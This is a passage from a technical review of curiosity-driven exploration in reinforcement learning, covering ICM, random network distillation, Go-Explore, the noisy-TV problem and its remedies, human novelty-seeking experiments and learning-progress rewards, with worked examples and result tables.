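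Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room 3D maze, built in the game engine VizDoom, where the only reward was 1 for reaching a vest. When the shortest route took about 270 steps, an agent without a bonus never learned the task, while the ICM agent learned it every time. It still did so when white noise covered 40% of its view, although a version that predicted pixels did much worse with the noise. With a route of about 350 steps, only the ICM agent ever succeeded, in 66% of runs, which presumably means two out of three because each condition had only three runs.

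They also trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with only the curiosity bonus as a reward. It got through more than 30% of the level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it in the part of the level it already knew, where little was left to surprise it.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did the same on a much larger scale. They trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with the error of a forward model as the only reward. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

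The researchers also hid from the agents when a game had ended, because the usual end-of-game signal reveals something about the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. In this study, dying simply returned the agent to the opening screens, which it could already predict.

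The study compared four choices of what the forward model should predict:

- raw pixels;
- the features of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them;
- inverse-dynamics features, learned as in ICM;
- random features, which come from an encoder that keeps its random starting weights and never learns.

Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere, and the autoencoder did no better than inverse-dynamics or random features and was less stable. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Another count in the appendix, based on most of the training period, gives 71% and 67%. Random features never change, so the forward model has a fixed target, and Atari screens may be simple enough that even a random encoder preserves the information that matters.

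The learned features worked better when the agent moved to new surroundings. Agents trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* explored a later level faster than agents that started from scratch, but when the later level had a different colour scheme, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features kept this advantage. Burda and colleagues also note that these features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

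More computation helped the curious agent considerably. With 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* running in parallel instead of 128, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than a random one. Where it did well, the design of the games helped. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the player knocks more of them out, so an agent that seeks surprise also scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, who have to hold the interest of human players, tend to put rewards where the new things are. Even in games the agent played well, seeking surprise did not always mean seeking points. In *Pong*, its rallies kept getting longer after its score had stopped rising, which suggests that it was trying to keep the ball in play rather than to win. When curious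 agents controlled both players, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

### Copying a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the prediction of what happens next. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks, each of which takes in the agent's current observation x and outputs a list of numbers. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same output as the target. The agent receives the size of the mismatch:

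r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor learns to match the target's output, which has no meaning in itself, only on the kinds of observation the agent has already had. A neural network tends to make smaller errors on inputs like those it trained on, so a small mismatch indicates that the agent has seen many similar screens. The error therefore works as a soft visit count that also credits visits to similar screens.

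Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, always with the same total number of images, then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller the error. The experiment also showed that ordinary training didn't teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible input, which is possible in principle and would leave nothing to count as new.

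Another advantage is that the target always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness in the world's response to an action does not add to the error. A model that predicts the next screen is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem because this randomness does add to its error.

RND's bonus is still not an accurate count of visits. Suppose that each training step on a screen shrinks the mismatch in every output by 10%. The bonus, which is the mean squared mismatch, then falls to 12% of its starting value after 10 visits and to 1% after 22, while a 1/√N bonus would need 10,000 visits to reach 1%. The actual rate depends on the network and its settings. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND: the random network needs suitable starting weights, and the bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*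 (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, then calculating the bonus from statistics of the result.

Burda and colleagues also changed how the agent adds up its rewards. An agent that stops counting future rewards at "game over" will avoid a risky jump towards a secret room, since dying would forfeit all the novelty still to come. They therefore kept counting intrinsic rewards past the end of a game. They couldn't do the same for extrinsic rewards, because the agent might then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Instead, they estimated the intrinsic and extrinsic returns separately and added the estimates together.

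Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The table gives average final scores on six games with rare rewards. The third column is for an agent that was the same except that its bonus was based on the error in predicting features of the next screen.

| Game | RND | Next-screen prediction error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
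| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

As far as Burda and colleagues knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one longer run, the agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. Even with no extrinsic reward, RND agents found more than half the rooms. The bonus also clearly helped in *Venture* and *Private Eye* but did little or nothing in the other three games.

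Once the trained agents had collected every reward they could reliably get, they began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents keep earning a bonus for such moments because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience.

### How much the bonus contributes

By 2018, reported scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* had risen from almost nothing to more than 8,000, but the learning algorithms and the amount of training had changed as well. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) separated these factors in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They trained the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses (ICM, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count). For comparison, they trained Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the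 action it rates highest but occasionally picks one at random. Every agent trained for 200 million frames.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, while ICM was only slightly better than ε-greedy. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in *Gravitar*, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses improved performance on a few and lowered it by about as much on others.

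Taïga and colleagues checked whether the comparison was unfair to the bonuses. Researchers usually tune settings such as the bonus weight on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the team retuned two of the methods on five easier games. Neither this nor extending training to a billion frames on the hard games changed the overall result. They conclude that better learning algorithms may explain more of the recent progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* than better bonuses do.

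Their experiment tests the bonuses alone, without the separate returns that Burda and colleagues used with RND, so it doesn't show how well the full RND method does. It also covers only games in which the agent receives the score as well. Even so, it is strong evidence that results on one game gave a misleading impression of the bonuses' general value. Researchers had called the other games hard because an older algorithm with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them, but Rainbow does not. This fits the conclusion from the optimal reward problem that better learners need such drives less.

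Implementation matters too, sometimes more than the choice of bonus. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rewrote eight intrinsic reward methods in a common framework and varied one detail at a time while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. RND scored zero on *Super Mario Bros.* when they simply divided each pixel value by 255 before passing it to the reward networks, instead of subtracting a running average and dividing by a running measure of spread, as Burda and colleagues did. A random network can't adjust to the scale of its inputs, so without proper rescaling it may give nearly the same output for every screen.

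Almost all of the eight methods also failed to explore unless the bonus was rescaled during training. Other design choices had no single best option. For example, initializing the networks with orthogonal weights helped RND in *Super Mario Bros.* but hurt it in DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent has to find a key and unlock a door.

Some of Yuan and colleagues' results differ greatly from earlier reports. On a 16 × 16 version of DoorKey, RND and ICM each succeeded 60% of the time in their tests, compared with 0% in earlier work. But their version of RIDE, which rewards the agent for causing large changes in what it observes, succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 25% in the earlier report. An older finding that a bonus doesn't work may therefore reflect a faulty setup, and a ranking of bonuses from different papers means little unless the papers used the same code.

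Yuan and colleagues also compared agents that estimated intrinsic and extrinsic returns separately with agents that estimated only their sum. In a maze where an agent without a bonus never found the goal, the agents with separate estimates did much better. Burda and colleagues had found no such benefit on *Montezuma's Revenge* when both returns stopped at the end of a game, so the benefit seems to depend on the task as well. When the maze changed at every attempt, the agent without a bonus reached the goal half the time, and the bonuses added little.

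### Detachment and derailment

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for finding new places but doesn't help it remember where they are. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) named two failures that can result.

*Detachment* happens when an agent loses track of a promising frontier. Suppose the maze agent starts between two long wings. It explores the first ten cells of the left wing, then happens to go right and spends many attempts there, until it knows the right wing well. The left wing still has unvisited cells, but they lie beyond ten cells whose bonus the agent has largely used up. In a small maze with an exact table of estimates, the agent might still return, because the estimates for those ten cells would record that something good lay beyond them. A neural network that has since trained only on the right wing may have lost that information.

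*Derailment* happens when the agent has learned the route to the frontier but can't complete it. Most agents add some randomness to their actions to explore, even on the way back to the frontier. If 5% of moves go wrong and a single wrong move is fatal, the agent will complete a 100-move route only about 0.6% of the time.

Pathak and colleagues ran into a similar problem in *Super Mario Bros.* A pit about 38% of the way through the first level takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Their agent never crossed it, so it received no sign that there was anything on the other side. On the third level, an agent that had already trained on the first got gradually worse with further training, because it had reached a point it couldn't pass and the bonus for everything before that point had almost run out.

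Go-Explore deals with both failures by keeping an archive. For each kind of screen the agent has reached, the archive stores a rough description and a way to get back there. The algorithm picks an entry, favoring those it has tried less often, and returns the agent to that point without exploring on the way. The agent then acts at random, and the algorithm adds any new kinds of screen to the archive. The archive prevents detachment because it doesn't lose entries, and returning before exploring prevents derailment. Novelty still guides the search, by deciding where the agent starts from rather than by adding to its reward.

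Taïga and colleagues credit Go-Explore with 400,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 8,000 for RND. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the original Go-Explore could return to a screen by restoring a saved copy of the game, which a robot in a real building can't do. It then needed a second stage of training to turn the routes it had found into a policy that could handle chance events. A later version learned a policy for returning to chosen points, so it didn't need saved copies.

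Other researchers kept the bonus but changed how long it lasts. NGU, the novelty method in the fruit-fly comparison, combines a bonus that fades over training with one that resets at each attempt. The second kind makes detachment less likely, because the familiar cells on the way to the frontier earn the agent a bonus again on each attempt. Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues built on NGU in 2020, trains a range of policies with different bonus weights and learns which to use at each stage. It was the first agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test set.

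## The noisy-TV problem and its remedies

An agent that earns reward for surprise can get stuck in front of anything random. The usual example is a television showing static. However long the agent watches, its world model can't predict the next picture, so the prediction error stays high and the reward keeps coming. This problem led Schmidhuber to change his reward in 1991. It returned once prediction-error bonuses became practical for agents that see through a camera, and researchers have since proposed several ways to separate static from things the agent could learn.

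### Reducible and irreducible error

Suppose that one pixel of the television is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. A model that has seen only a few pictures might predict 0.8, and its squared error would then average 0.34. In general,

average squared error = variance of the pixel + (prediction − true average)²

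and in this case the two parts are 0.25 and 0.09. More experience can remove the 0.09, which is the reducible (or epistemic) part. Nothing can remove the 0.25, which is the irreducible (or aleatoric) part. A pixel on a plain wall has no variance, so all of the error there is reducible.

A surprise bonus rewards an agent for its total prediction error, including error from noise it cannot learn to predict. As the agent's model improves, the bonus for watching the wall falls to zero, while the bonus for watching the television stays at 0.25 per pixel. Learning therefore makes the television more attractive compared with everything else.

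In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) further divide the reducible error into error from the model's limited form and error from its limited experience. They argue that a curious agent should look for the second kind, because visiting a place can correct it. However, the agent observes only the sum of these two errors and the irreducible error.

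### When the agent holds the remote control

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes learning progress as the remedy, distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) handles the first kind because its features tend to leave out anything the agent's actions don't affect, such as a flickering lamp in a maze.

Suppose the maze also has a switch that turns the lamp a random colour. A change of colour is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the switch, so the encoder learns to represent the lamp. The forward model still can't predict the next colour, so the agent earns a reward for every press. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a 3D maze with a television under the agent's control, and wrote that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can "reward itself without making any actual progress".

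RND avoids the part of the problem caused by predicting what happens next, but its bonus fades only as screens become familiar. A television with 200 pixels, each black or white, can show about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ different pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The predictor network could still learn to copy the target network on static in general, though how well depends on the noise and the network.

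### A grid that is half noise

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares rewards under these conditions in a 30 × 30 grid where every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same picture, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's pictures. In the right half, each cell shows a new random picture at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time, and its moves always succeed. The world model predicts each cell's picture from its row and column.

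The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the predicted and actual pixel values. In the noisy half, the model can do no better than predict 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. A surprise bonus therefore stays at about 7 per visit there indefinitely, while in the left half it falls towards zero.

Bhaskara and Wang's reward starts from an ideal that would take too much computation. After each training step, the agent would receive a reward equal to the total fall in the model's error over everything the agent has seen. Suppose the error on one past visit goes from 6 to 5, then to 3 and finally to 1 as training continues. The falls of 1, 2 and 2 add up to 5, which is the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The intermediate values cancel, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier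 ones. The agent therefore doesn't need to retest the model on its whole history. It only needs to know what error will remain for the current cell when training is over.

A second, smaller network called the critic estimates that remaining error. At each step:

1. The world model predicts the picture, and the program records the error.
2. The world model trains once on the actual picture, and the program measures the error again.
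3. The critic trains to predict this second error from the cell's position.
4. The agent receives the first error minus the critic's new estimate, or 0 if the difference is negative.

In a noisy cell, the critic's estimate climbs to about 7.07 and the reward disappears. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning for the reward, and each visit gives the critic another example to learn from. The method depends on the critic learning faster than the world model. This is plausible because it is easier to learn how hard a cell is to predict than to learn what the cell shows. The critic's estimate for noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

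Two older rewards are special cases of this one. Fixing the critic's estimate at zero gives Schmidhuber's original reward for surprise. Replacing the estimate with the second error itself gives a reward for one-step improvement, the simplest form of learning progress.

The table shows the world model's average error on the 450 learnable cells at the end of training, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent among those cells. Each figure is an average over five runs.

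| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the noise level known | 1.74 | 95.3% |

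The agent that sought surprise learned nothing about the left half, since a model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have the same error there, 7.07. RND failed in the same way when it received the picture, but not when it received the position, because a position can become familiar. The reward for one-step improvement unintentionally rewards noise, because training on a random picture moves the next prediction towards that picture, so the measured error falls even though the next picture is unrelated.

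Random walking beat four of the curious agents. It does well in this grid because the learnable half begins next to the starting cell and nothing blocks the way. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do far worse in a maze. Comparing agents with a random walker is still a useful way to test whether a bonus helps, and bonuses have done badly in similar comparisons elsewhere. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in which the agent carries the television with it and can watch at any time. Only one of the bonus methods in that test scored higher than an agent with no bonus, by 0.9 to 0.85, and even that method gave its largest bonus for watching the television.

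Bhaskara and Wang attribute the counting agent's high error to time wasted on noisy cells, but that agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random walker did and still finished with more than twice the error. A version of Curiosity-Critic that used a separate running average for each cell instead of a network spent only 32% of its time in the learnable half and finished with an error of 1.91. The order in which an agent visits the cells may also matter, because a network that trains on one picture at a time can lose what it learned earlier.

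Bhaskara and Wang's workshop paper tests Curiosity-Critic on one small grid, where the agent always knows exactly which cell it is in. The method beat the random walk in all five pairs of runs, but one pair was close (1.93 to 2.03), and one bad run by the random walker accounts for much of the average gap. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method on video games or simulated robots, where the critic would have to judge from images which parts of the world are noisy.

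### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had already subtracted an estimate of the noise from the error, but they got the estimate from the world model itself. Their network has two outputs for each pixel: a prediction of its next value, x̂, and a prediction of how much the true value x will vary around it, σ̂². Training minimises

½ × [(x − x̂)² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂²]

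averaged over pixels and time steps. The network can reduce the cost of an error by predicting a large σ̂², but the second term charges it for doing so. When λ is 1, the cheapest σ̂² for any kind of pixel is its average squared error. The agent's reward is the average over pixels of

(x − x̂)² − η σ̂²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested subtracting noise from the reward without an agent, using pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept making larger errors on the random pairs, so those pairs would have kept producing a larger reward. With the noise subtracted, both kinds of pair ended up producing about the same reward.

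They then put agents in grid worlds of four and six rooms and gave them a remote control, an action that only filled about half of the next view with random values. Without the remote control, agents with either bonus visited more places than an agent with no bonus. With it, the ordinary curious agent explored far less, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected.

In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the extra action replaced the next frame with random grey photographs, and the agents had no reward but curiosity. The noise-subtracting agent did best when this television was available, and both RND and ICM were vulnerable to it. Without the television, RND and ICM did better than the noise-subtracting agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method predicts raw pixels, a weak starting point for curiosity, so part of this gap may come from the use of pixels rather than from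 the subtraction.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that was already part of an Atari game. In *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car moves to a new maze. An ICM agent trained on curiosity alone kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, because neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions were predictable. It scored well because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car. When they added noise subtraction, the car covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. Studies of curious agents often use the score to measure exploration, which in this case would have wrongly suggested that the trapped agent explored better.

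The method needs only one network, but the designer has to set λ and η, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues used different values for the grid rooms and for the games. Its main weakness is that σ̂² is trained on the total error. Early in training, much of that error is reducible, and the network cannot reliably separate the reducible part from the noise. If σ̂² rises to match the error before x̂ improves, the reward for a fully learnable place disappears. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation is not guaranteed, and that the noise estimates may become less reliable as the agent moves further into the unfamiliar territory it is meant to explore.

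### Disagreement among several world models

Another remedy doesn't measure the error at all. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five world models side by side. Each has different starting weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The agent's reward is the spread of their predictions:

r_intrinsic = average over the models of ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

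where f_k(s, a) is what model k predicts after action a in state s, and f̄ is the average of the five predictions.

In a place the agent has never visited, the models have no common evidence, so they predict different things. After enough visits to a learnable place, they all predict what is there. They also come to agree about the television, because each learns that the best prediction for every pixel is the average, 0.5. If each model simply averaged the pictures it had trained on, the variance of its prediction for a pixel would be about 0.25/n after n pictures. After 100 pictures, the disagreement bonus for a television with 200 pixels would be about 0.5, while a surprise bonus based on squared error would stay at about 50.

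The models can agree on the average outcome wherever the randomness comes from, so the method should still work when the agent can change the channel with a remote control or when a robot's movements sometimes slip. On Atari games with little randomness, the disagreement bonus did as well as earlier bonuses or slightly better.

The reward also doesn't depend on what happens next, so an agent can compute the disagreement for an action before taking it. Pathak and colleagues used this to improve the policy directly by differentiating the reward, rather than by trial and error. This made learning efficient enough for a real robot arm to learn to interact with objects from scratch.

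The obvious drawback of disagreement is the computation needed for the extra models. Bhaskara and Wang left it out of their comparison because they considered it substantially more computationally demanding than rewards that use a single model. According to *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), an ensemble adds little computation if its members are light networks that predict one step ahead and train together in parallel. Both claims can be true, since five copies of a large world model need about five times as much computation as one, while five small predictors attached to a single large model need much less.

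### Not paying twice for the same gap

An agent with a world model can also practise in imagination, by running short sequences of actions through the model. If the reward for each imagined step is the models' disagreement there, a plan that passes the same uncertain junction five times earns the bonus five times, although the later visits would teach the agent little that the first had not. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a reward that they call conditional information gain. For step t of a plan it is

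r_t = log(K_tt + N − R_t)

K_tt is the disagreement among the models at step t, and N is an estimate of the noise, which comes from the models' past errors. R_t is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps of the plan already account for. For the second step of a plan,

R₂ = K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + N)

where K₁₂ measures how far the models disagree in the same way at both steps. Take a plan in which the disagreement is 4 at each step and the noise is 1. If the two steps concern unrelated things, K₁₂ is 0 and the second step earns log 5, about 1.6. If they concern the same thing, K₁₂ is 4 and R₂ is 16/5, or 3.2, so the second step earns only log 1.8, about 0.6.

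Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on twelve tasks, five of which included a television that the agent's actions affected. In the three grid tasks with a television, the agent's success rate fell to almost zero with RND, ICM and three other bonuses. It kept succeeding only with plain disagreement and conditional information gain, and it succeeded more often with conditional information gain on all three tasks. These results are better evidence that disagreement filters out noise than those from the small grid, because the tasks were harder and the methods shared the same underlying agent.

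The new reward didn't always perform best. On one grid task without a television, a bonus for visiting varied states led to about twice as many successes. On a button puzzle with a television, combining plain disagreement with a bonus for new states within each attempt covered more configurations, a result for which Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. The method also requires the ensemble, and part of its computation grows with the cube of the plan's length. This part is negligible for the 15-step plans they used, but could become prohibitive for plans of several hundred steps.

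None of the six methods that Joseph and colleagues tested subtracts noise, and Bhaskara and Wang did not test disagreement, so neither experiment shows which kind of filter works better.

### What people do

Researchers had long believed that people don't have this problem, since nobody watches static for long. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which people could act. Participants saw a picture with three discs beneath it, and clicking a disc led to another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two others were traps that set people back. From the fourth picture on the path, one disc led to a random picture from a set of 50. In each of those, two discs led to another random picture from the set and the third led back to the path.

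Participants had to reach a goal five times, and they knew that there were three goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. In practice they always reached the same goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others was negligible. The researchers randomly chose that goal's value for each participant. After the first round, participants who had found the 4-franc goal had nothing to gain from looking further, whereas those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking.

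The 57 people in the analysis soon learned to avoid the traps, but they were drawn to the random pictures. Participants with the 2-franc goal spent the most time there, and their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds, although they could have worked out that this part of the world was a dead end. Some participants with the 4-franc goal also kept going back. Most participants knew the way to the goal. When the researchers asked them afterwards to draw how the pictures were connected, 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, and at least 75% got each link right.

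Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted learning agents with different intrinsic rewards to people's choices. An agent that sought novelty, meaning pictures it had rarely seen, matched most participants best. An agent that sought information about how the pictures were connected came second, ahead of agents that sought surprise or had no intrinsic reward. By the fifth round, the novelty-seeking agent predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Novelty-seeking can explain the lasting attraction of the random pictures, because each of the 50 turns up rarely and so stays newer than the pictures on the path, which everyone has to pass in every round.

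The fitted agent has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a good summary of the choices, not as proof of what goes on in people's heads. The participants were campus volunteers with an average age of 24. Nobody told them whether the pictures would follow fixed rules, so some may have suspected a hidden pattern. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) reports that novelty-seeking also best accounted for people's choices in an earlier search task, but suggests that people whose goal was to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

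The random pictures also differ from static, because people could recognise each one and only the order was unpredictable. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the task to switching channels and to endless scrolling on social media, where users keep looking for new videos although they have better things to do. A viewer can understand and remember each of these videos, so a filter that removes only noise would let them through.

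### Learnable but worthless

The same is true of the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid. Its pictures are arbitrary patterns, so an agent that masters all 450 of them has learned little it could use elsewhere. The agent that knew the true noise level spent 95% of its late training on them. This counted as success because Bhaskara and Wang scored the agents on how well they predicted those patterns. If the agent had been given any other task, the same behaviour would have been a failure.

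Noise filters don't stop an agent from being drawn to useless details that it can learn, because they measure how much the agent could learn, not how useful the knowledge would be. Suppose one wall of a maze has wallpaper with 200 fixed black and white pixels, and two pixels elsewhere show whether a door is locked, according to a rule the agent could discover. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has a total squared error of 50 on the wallpaper and 0.5 on the door. The agent could eliminate all of this error by learning, so it can earn a hundred times as much reward from the wallpaper, although only the door affects whether it gets out.

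Unlike static, which occupies the agent forever, a patterned wallpaper stops being rewarding once the agent has learned the pattern. But a large world always has another wall to learn, so a drive that rewards learnable detail can occupy an agent for its whole training while working as designed.

Some things are neither random nor practically learnable. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but their motion is so hard to predict that an agent rewarded for its errors may play with them indefinitely. Disagreement should fade here too, as the models settle on the same average prediction. Bhaskara and Wang's critic likewise estimates the error that a particular world model will be left with, whether from chance or from the model's own limits. They count this as an advantage, because a limited model should train where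 it can improve. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a reason to practise anything beyond its present ability, including skills it might need later, such as using keys to open doors.

Giving the agent a goal is one way to keep it from exploring things that aren't worth learning. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that gives the agent a single target state and no reward. The agent heads for states whose learned descriptions resemble the target's. When it explores a region without finding the target, training makes the descriptions of that region less like the target's, and the agent goes elsewhere. It will therefore leave a wallpapered wall that doesn't contain the target, even if it could still learn more of the wallpaper's pattern. Experiments in small mazes and the Tower of Hanoi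 puzzle confirmed this behavior, but the method works only when the designer can specify the target in advance. Without a target, something else has to choose what the agent learns, and some designers now use a language model for this.

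## Rewards for learning progress

Learning-progress methods reward an agent only while its predictions or its success at a task are improving, so the agent gets no reward for observing random static or a pattern it already knows. Improvement is hard to measure because the agent must infer it from its errors. Researchers first measured improvement in a world model's predictions, and later in an agent's success at whole tasks.

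### One-step improvement and compression progress

The agent in Schmidhuber's 1991 system learned by the Q update, so it could head for a place several moves away if it expected its model to improve there. The simplest learning-progress reward is the one-step improvement, which Bhaskara and Wang tested in their grid. It also rewards the agent for observing static.

Schmidhuber's later version measures how briefly the agent can record its whole past. In the form he gave in 2010, the reward is

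r_intrinsic = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is everything the agent has observed so far, p_old and p_new are its compression program before and after the latest learning step, and C is the number of bits the program needs to store h. Suppose a wall shows 200 black or white pixels, which take 200 bits to store one by one. If the agent discovers that the right half mirrors the left, it can store 100 pixels and a rule. With a rule of 20 bits, the reward is 80. A picture of static takes 200 bits however long the agent studies it. Memorising it doesn't help, provided that C also counts the bits of the program, because the copy inside the program takes up as much room as the picture did.

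An agent rewarded for compression progress, unlike one rewarded for one-step improvement, can earn reward without a new observation, by finding a pattern in old ones. It gets no reward for a regularity too complex for its compressor, and no further reward for a pattern it already stores compactly. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes the principle as an explanation of beauty, science, music and jokes as well as curiosity. It distinguishes the beautiful, which compresses well, from the interesting, which is still becoming easier to compress. The exact version takes too much computation to be used for training agents, since the program has to go through the entire history after every change. The 2010 overview therefore treats it as an ideal and lists practical approximations, starting with the 1991 system.

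### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to choose the order in which it learned tasks. Roboticists often write easier versions of a task by hand and present them one after another. That is impractical for thousands of tasks, and people are bad at judging what is easy for a particular learning algorithm. Oudeyer and colleagues also rejected prediction error as a reward, because a robot rewarded this way might run into a wall over and over if it can't predict how it will bounce.

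Comparing recent errors with earlier ones also fails once a robot can do several things, because it rewards the robot more for switching to an activity with lower error than for practising. Suppose the robot's average error is 8 when it tries to grip a toy and 2 when it follows a moving object with its camera. When it switches from gripping to following, its error drops by 6 and it collects a large reward, although it has learned nothing.

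Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares prediction errors only between similar situations. It sorts the robot's experiences into regions according to what the robot sensed and did, and splits a region in two once it has enough examples. The algorithm records the prediction errors in each region and measures learning progress as the fall in average error from an earlier stretch of the record to a recent one. Before moving, the robot considers several possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and usually picks the action whose region has the fastest-falling error. It occasionally acts at random to gather data about regions it would otherwise ignore.

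Oudeyer and colleagues put the robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to handle. It started with situations that were easy to learn, moved in stages to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. The researchers had not programmed this order, but they had chosen the robot's sensors, its movements, and the objects on the mat, which determined which situations would be easy for it.

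### Learning Progress Monitoring

Splitting experience into regions works when each experience is a short list of numbers, but a camera image has thousands. Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes, uses a second neural network instead. The reward is

r_intrinsic = g(o, a) − ε

Here ε is the logarithm of the current world model's mean squared error in predicting the observation that follows action a in situation o. The second network, g, estimates the same quantity for the previous version of the world model. The program keeps a queue of recent errors and updates both networks at regular intervals. At each update, g trains on errors that the previous version made.

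For static, the squared error per pixel is 0.25 under both versions of the model, so the reward is zero. If the error on a wall has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, the reward is log(0.25/0.20), or about 0.22. Unlike one-step improvement, LPM tests the current model on an observation before training on it, so the agent gets no reward for memorising a random picture. But the logarithm gives the same reward for a fall from 0.025 to 0.020, so small refinements to something the agent almost knows can still be worth practising for.

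*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that if the noise follows a normal distribution, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain, the amount by which new data reduce the agent's uncertainty about its model. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the two rise together, because a smaller information gain could still produce a larger reward.

The first test reused Mavor-Parker and colleagues' pairs of digits. LPM's reward for both the fixed and the random pairs reached zero after about 150 training steps. The reward from noise subtraction took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it was higher for the random pairs.

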